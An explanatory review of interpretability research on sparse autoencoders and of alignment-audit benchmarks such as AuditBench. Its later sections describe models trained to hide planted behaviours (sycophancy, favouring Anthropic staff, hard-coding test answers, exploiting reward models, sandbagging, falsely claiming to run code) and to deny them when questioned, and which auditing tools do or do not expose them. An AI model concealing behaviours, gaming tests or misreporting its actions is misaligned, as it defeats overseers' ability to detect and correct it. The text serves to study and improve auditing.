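The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language. They can steer the model with a feature by adding a multiple of its column of D to the activation.

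Features of the residual stream are vectors, but in many newer recurrent models the state is a matrix. For each token, the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 models write the outer product of a key k and a value v to the state. If k = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4), the write is a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). A residual-stream feature can't replace this write because it has the wrong shape.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains autoencoders whose features have the same form as the model's writes. Its main test replaces one write with the most active feature and uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's final prediction changes. It compares this change with the change from deleting the write without replacing it.

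| Model and layer | Feature better than deletion | Median change with feature | Median change with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 93.9% | 2.07 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 91.2% | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 92.3% | 1.82 | 2.58 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 88.1% | 0.97 | 1.62 |

Random features did worse than deletion, so the learned directions matter. But beating deletion is a low standard, and in layer 1 the replacement still changed the prediction almost three-quarters as much as deletion did.

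The test failed on other models. In Qwen3.5-4B, features beat deletion only 48 per cent of the time, although its autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's. In RWKV-7, the rate was 45.3 per cent. Young also derived a formula for how a write changes a token's score. It explained 98 per cent of the variance in measured effects for typical features in the small Qwen model, but on Mamba-2 it did worse than always guessing the average. Edits based on the formula made certain unlikely tokens appear in every continuation from the small Qwen model, up from a third, but never succeeded in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. Success on the replacement test therefore didn't predict whether steering would work.

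### Models that fill in masked text

A diffusion language model starts from masked tokens, predicts them all, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats. A researcher training a sparse autoencoder on such a model has to choose whether to use activations from masked or visible positions. Steering has to act at every step, because the model runs again each time.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size. They scored steering by how much more of the intended concept appeared in the text, plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency (usually negative). The table gives the concept gain, then the overall score. The Dream results use an autoencoder trained on masked positions.

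| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03, −0.02 | 0.29, 0.29 |

Dream's advantage in layer 1 comes entirely from losing less fluency, while in layer 27 its concept gain is far larger. Wang and colleagues used the same range of steering strengths for both models, but they steered Dream at every position in each of 30 steps. The difference may therefore reflect the amount of steering as well as the quality of the features.

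Researchers commonly measure an autoencoder's quality by replacing a layer's activations with its reconstruction of them and counting any rise in the model's prediction error as lost information. In Dream's early layers, the error sometimes fell. This counts as better than perfect under the usual score, but an exact reconstruction would have left the error unchanged, so the autoencoder must have altered the model's computation.

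Feature attribution needs a similar adjustment. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) extended integrated gradients to score each prompt token at every layer and generation step. They used the method to test whether the model DiffuGPT-M uses the prompt at different depths for "yes" and "no" answers. The scores for both answers centred just above layer 7 of 24, which counts against a difference. They recommend the method as a first check before an intervention because it takes little compute.

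### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

If two architectures learned the same features, tools might transfer between them more easily. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features from the middle layers of Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each pair of features, they computed the Jaccard similarity:

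J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

They then found the best Pythia match for each Mamba feature and classed a pair as aligned if J was above 0.35. Of the 12,288 Mamba features, 12,285 had an aligned match, which they describe as near-total convergence.

The scores themselves are much less impressive, with the best matches ranging from 0.234 to 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing that range. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a J of 0.41 means they share only about 58 of them.

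Chance could also produce such scores. If two unrelated features are active on shares p and q of the tokens, their expected similarity is:

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

If two features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, their expected Jaccard index J by chance is about 0.005, so a score of 0.4 would be strong evidence of a match. But if one feature is active on 38 per cent of tokens and the other on all of them, J is 0.38 whatever they represent. The comparison counted any activation above zero, which makes it more likely that features are active on a large share of tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are needed as a baseline.

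The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, which raises the best match score. The search also only matched Mamba features to Pythia features, not the reverse. At least 20,480 Pythia features were not the best match for any Mamba feature, so the result can't show that Mamba has all of Pythia's features. Mamba's smaller dictionary may also have combined unrelated patterns into one feature. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and foreign words in capitals, while its Pythia match responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that Mamba's limited memory caused this, but they accept that the smaller dictionary could be responsible.

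The study concludes that circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering are likely to transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity". It includes no interventions, and even perfect matches between features wouldn't establish this, because two features can be active on the same tokens while later layers use one and ignore the other, as with the second unit of network B. Testing the claim would require steering both features in a matched pair and checking whether the two models change in the same way. Residual-stream features are also not direct evidence of what Mamba's state holds.

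### Transformers with random weights

A language model can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have another AI system read passages on which a feature is active and describe the feature. A judge then uses the description to identify where the feature is active in other passages. The judge's accuracy is the auto-interpretability score, and guessing scores 0.5.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with models at the very start of training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

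In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. Reconstruction accuracy was also often similar for trained and random weights. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that autoencoders explained about the same share of variance in trained and untrained Pythia-70m.

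The contrast with the control suggests a reason. A random network still turns the same token into related activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "nature", and a judge can easily recognise it. In a single layer, if an input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the feature directions but keeps the same sparse coefficients z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

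Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished the trained models from the random ones, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but in the random models most features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

Another possible check is whether a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a new seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights had high description scores but did not reappear across seeds. However, fewer than 1 per cent of the features in Young's small Qwen model had a close match across seeds, and the features still outperformed deletion. A feature that does not reappear may therefore still be useful.

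Some feature-finding methods produce far fewer false positives on untrained controls. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features from a model's raw activation dimensions without training an autoencoder. None of 175 features passed the method's threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze its feature directions, froze the weights that determine when each feature is active, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also similar for reading concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and for targeted edits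 (0.73 against 0.72).

Even with the limit on movement, this version can learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That still allowed it to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. The same tool can therefore succeed or fail depending on how often features occur, and the variance explained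 is a poor guide to which has happened.

### What defenders reply

Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and other work in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter drawing on replies by the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considers Heap and colleagues' results valid but thinks they partly reflect how the descriptions are written and scored. This is a fair defence of the autoencoders but not of the scores, because if single-token features are the easiest to describe, the average score over all features can be high even when none of them is abstract.

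*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims often conflated in these arguments: that an autoencoder recovers the true features, that people can interpret the features it finds, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

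Even a successful edit may work only through a dormant pathway, a problem that Grant and colleagues raised. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that can be illustrated with two numbers, c and d. Suppose c is 1 or −1 depending on a concept, but later layers ignore it, while d affects the answer but is 0 on every real input. A researcher takes the activation (c, d) = (1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal c = d with the one from (−1, 0), which gives (0, −1). The answer changes because d is no longer 0, although the model uses neither c nor d to produce its answers on real inputs.

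Edits with an autoencoder carry a further risk, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction also discards whatever the autoencoder missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the feature:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of features, and the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

If the aim is only to control a model, the relevant comparison is between autoencoders and simpler tools. In one benchmark that the survey covers, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

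## Auditing tools on language models trained to hide behaviours

In an alignment audit, an auditor tries to find out whether an AI model does things its developers didn't intend. The auditor usually doesn't know what to look for, and asking the model may not help. A tool is useful here if it leads the auditor to the right conclusion. Accurate reconstructions and readable features don't guarantee this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested twelve tools this way on 56 language models in which they had planted a behaviour.

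### Planting a behaviour and training against admitting it

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treat everyone else normally, and others slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

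Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from transcripts of example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Others learned from synthetic documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, which describe the behaviour as something evaluators had observed. During the audits, every model is told that it is PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported admissions on about 9 per cent of test prompts for transcript models and 51 per cent for document models. They therefore trained the models further, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate conversations with the admissions edited out. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original conversations, rewarding the edited replies and penalising the admissions. After KTO, the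 rates were about 1 per cent for transcript models and 2 per cent for document models.

Two ways of planting and two ways of discouraging admissions make four training configurations, and all 14 behaviours appear in each.

Training can also add behaviours that nobody planned. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched the records of their first audits, they found that many KTO models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. This happened because, on average, 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. In the worst-affected model, 66.3 per cent of responses in a targeted test contained an invented message, which fell to 0.6 per cent after retraining on corrected data. The researchers then reran all the experiments. In the first audits, an auditor who reported the invented messages would have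 been right about the model but received no credit under the grading.

### Twelve tools and an AI investigator

The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target model and add to the target's instructions. It has no other tools in the baseline condition and one extra tool in each other condition. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations.

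| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's reply |
| User sampling | Makes the model write the user's next message |
| Text completion | Makes the model continue plain text outside a chat |
| Scaffolded versions of these three | A second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results |
| Petri | Gives access to 50 conversations from an automated audit with standard scenarios |
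| Honesty steering | Steers the model with the difference between honest and deceptive replies |
| Prefill steering | Steers it with the difference between prefills that draw out admissions and neutral ones |
| Sparse autoencoder | Lists the features active on 50 general questions |
| Logit lens | Lists tokens predicted from a middle layer |
| Activation oracle | Uses a language model trained to describe activations in words |

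The investigator works until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks whether any of the ten is right. Each tool gets 16 runs per target, 896 in total, and its success rate is the share of runs with at least one correct guess.

Wrong guesses aren't penalised, so a run can succeed even if the investigator doesn't know which of its ten guesses is correct. Flattery, for example, is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot. A useful control would be to audit the original Llama in the same way and count how often the ten guesses include one of the 14 behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included this kind of check. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two benign ones. The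 test involved only five models, and the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, but it did penalise false alarms.

### Success by tool and by training

The scaffolded black-box tools had the highest success rates:

| Tool | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
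| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 58 per cent average for scaffolded text completion is also misleading. The tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Each configuration has the same number of models, so the tool's average on the transcript models must be about 31 per cent.

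White-box tools helped in one of four configurations. On document models with SFT, the five white-box tools averaged a success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On transcript models with SFT, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. On KTO models, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models.

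The tools' average success rate was 51.3 per cent on document models with SFT, the easiest configuration, and 22.2 per cent on transcript models with KTO, the hardest. On the hardest configuration, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Someone who had tested the tools only on document models with SFT would have recommended several that are useless or harmful on the other models.

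Even the white-box gain on the easiest configuration looks smaller when counted in models. Each configuration has 14 models, so a tool that always found one behaviour that chat always missed would gain 7.1 points. Much of the activation oracles' gain came from one model, which expresses scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with activation oracles, a difference that by itself adds 5.8 points to the oracles' average. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator identified it in 8 runs, after the features pointed towards AI governance.

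That model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools, for example to choose the steering strength. All 12 were trained with SFT and none with KTO. Because the reported results include these models, part of the drop from SFT to KTO may come from tuning the tools on SFT models. Repeating the comparison without the 12 models would show how much of the drop this explains.

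The difference between document and transcript models has more than one possible cause. Text completion has a model continue plain text, so it suits the document models, which learned their behaviours from plain text. But the document models also learned from 40,000 documents that were all about the behaviour, while the transcript models learned from 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Document models might be harder to audit if their training included as much ordinary material.

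The best tool also depended on the behaviour. With Petri, the investigator discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model agrees with users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, Petri reduced the number of successful runs from 60 to 37.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Running the full investigation is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also developed quicker tests of each tool's output. In one, a language model reads the output from a fixed set of inputs and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge who knows the behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

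In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in document models, but for those same behaviours the plain version led to the right answer in only about 15 per cent of runs. Both versions used the same underlying technique, and the scaffolded one generated many varied inputs without relying on the investigator to think of them. With prefilling, the investigator often supplied opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

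A tool can also divert investigators from a method that works. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with only chat. Half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these. On document models with SFT, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

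The hardest step was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed a closely related feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which the investigator misread as sycophancy.

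The programming feature is strong evidence to a judge who already knows the answer, but only a hint to an investigator choosing among thousands of possible behaviours. In Lindsay's scheme, the same output could therefore count as "Actionable" for one person and merely "Interpretable" for another. Evaluations of a tool should therefore specify who used it as well as which network it was used on. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding, so the low scores of some tools may improve.

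A test result also applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. *AuditBench* found honesty steering harmful overall, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a redesign that worked far better on the document models. The redesign changed both the examples used to find the honesty direction and the way the steering is applied. The investigator found the behaviour in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs with the redesigned tool, compared with 35 to 39 per cent with the original and 42 to 44 per cent without steering. The comparison did not include transcript models, so whether the redesign would help on them is unknown.

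### Traces left by fine-tuning

Sheshadri and colleagues list two main limits of their benchmark. Their main results come from one base model, and they added every behaviour deliberately by fine-tuning on a narrow set of data. A behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network. Their main reason for concern is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which they describe as showing that fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations, and that simple tools can sometimes recover the topic of the training data.

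Some tools exploit such traces directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and splits each table of differences into simpler parts, ordered by size:

W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ gives the size of its part of the change. The method keeps only the first part, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the new behaviour there. On AuditBench, it did much better than earlier tools on document models but hardly better than the baseline on transcript models. The transcript models' behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, so narrow fine-tuning alone isn't enough for this tool to work.

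To find out how much tools depend on such artefacts, Szablewski and colleagues trained seven versions of each of their models from another base model, OLMo. For six versions, they added the behaviour after normal training had finished, using transcripts, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. For the seventh, they mixed the relevant examples into OLMo's original preference training, which they could do because OLMo's training data is public. This is closer to how a real developer might introduce a behaviour by accident.

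The training method also mattered in a medical setting. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to have demographic biases in clinical reasoning. Those trained on preference pairs stayed closer to the base model than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers propose checking that every such model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities and has natural-looking activations. In their audits, an AI investigator's success at finding the biases varied with the results of these checks.

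### Tests on Qwen and other base models

Sheshadri and colleagues also made versions of their models from Qwen 3 14B, and other researchers have tried new tools on them. One such tool is the introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour. To train it, researchers first make many models θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with known behaviours whose descriptions are y₁, y₂ and so on. They then look for a single adapter τ that minimises:

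average over i of error(θᵢ + τ, yᵢ)

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 59 per cent on the Llama models when the investigator was given an adapter, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The best older tool reaches 58.0 per cent in the corrected *AuditBench* results, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it first appeared.

Results on Qwen were much weaker. Shenoy and colleagues asked the models directly and measured the share of answers that named the behaviour. The adapter trained on five categories of behaviour succeeded only 10 per cent of the time on the Qwen versions of AuditBench, and adding more categories didn't help. An adapter trained on seven categories succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time on new behaviours from those same categories.

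Adapters also produce false alarms. On the base model, many of the behaviours they report come from their own training set. In a test on two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0 per cent of answers mentioned underperformance, but so did 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models without that behaviour.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, tried to improve transfer by creating extra training models. They average the weights of two existing models:

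θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

If θ₁ flatters users and θ₂ makes spelling mistakes, the adapter has to describe both behaviours for the blend. Using these blends raised the share of correct answers on the Qwen models from about 15 to about 20 per cent. On transcript models, the gains were 5.1 points with SFT and 7.3 with KTO. On document models, they were 3.7 points with SFT but only 0.36 with KTO, where the ordinary adapter was right only about 8 per cent of the time.

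Document models with KTO were the hardest for these adapters, although scaffolded text completion had solved more than four-fifths of the runs on their Llama counterparts. The two results differ in base model, tool and measure, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. Plausibly, it occurred because the adapters learned mostly from models trained on example responses, which resemble the transcript models. If so, which configuration is hardest depends on the tool.

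Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, took a different approach. They train a model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small random share p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer changes. Their measure is:

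R = (behaviour score after training a share p) / (score after training all of them)

The experiment used seven Qwen transcript models with KTO that clearly showed their behaviours. All seven learned related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen, most clearly when 10 to 20 per cent of the trainable weights could change. However, the original Qwen had none of the extra training, which might also explain the difference. A better control would be an AuditBench model with a different behaviour. Kane and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on five models of their own, and four learned their own behaviour far more readily than the others.

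They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it didn't run, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. This suggests that the method doesn't depend entirely on traces of narrow fine-tuning. But the auditor must first suspect a particular behaviour, the step AuditBench's investigator found hardest.

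### Naming a behaviour and explaining it

AuditBench counts a guess as correct if it describes the hidden behaviour. The same description is correct for all four models with that behaviour, even though they learned it differently and the tools give different results on them. If the models produce the behaviour through different internal steps, an auditor gets no credit for discovering those steps. The compiled transformers used to test circuit discovery have a known mechanism to grade against, but for AuditBench's models only the behaviour is known.

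An investigator that correctly names a hidden behaviour can have evidence for its answer, rather than just a lucky guess. With scaffolded user sampling, one model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies and found that it favoured those from Anthropic. The result could have contradicted the prediction about how the model's replies depend on the user, but it confirmed it. The experiment didn't test any claim about what happens inside the model.

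*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example of a test that does. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin". Researchers proposed that the model first activates an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This tested a prediction about a step between the question and the answer, and the prediction would probably have failed if the proposed step were wrong.

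Šekrst and Geld mainly discuss a tool that translates an activation into English. The translation counts as good if a second network can rebuild the activation from it. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Asking an auditor to guess a hidden behaviour has a similar weakness when used to test explanations, because the auditor can guess correctly without knowing what produces the behaviour.

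Shenoy and colleagues also applied an adapter to a model with 52 behaviours that all serve one hidden aim, which is to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model's answers with the adapter acknowledged 16 of the behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim. An auditor who knew only those 16 would have little basis for predicting the other 36. Knowing the aim and the scoring flaws would help, but finding which activations represent the aim would still require an intervention.
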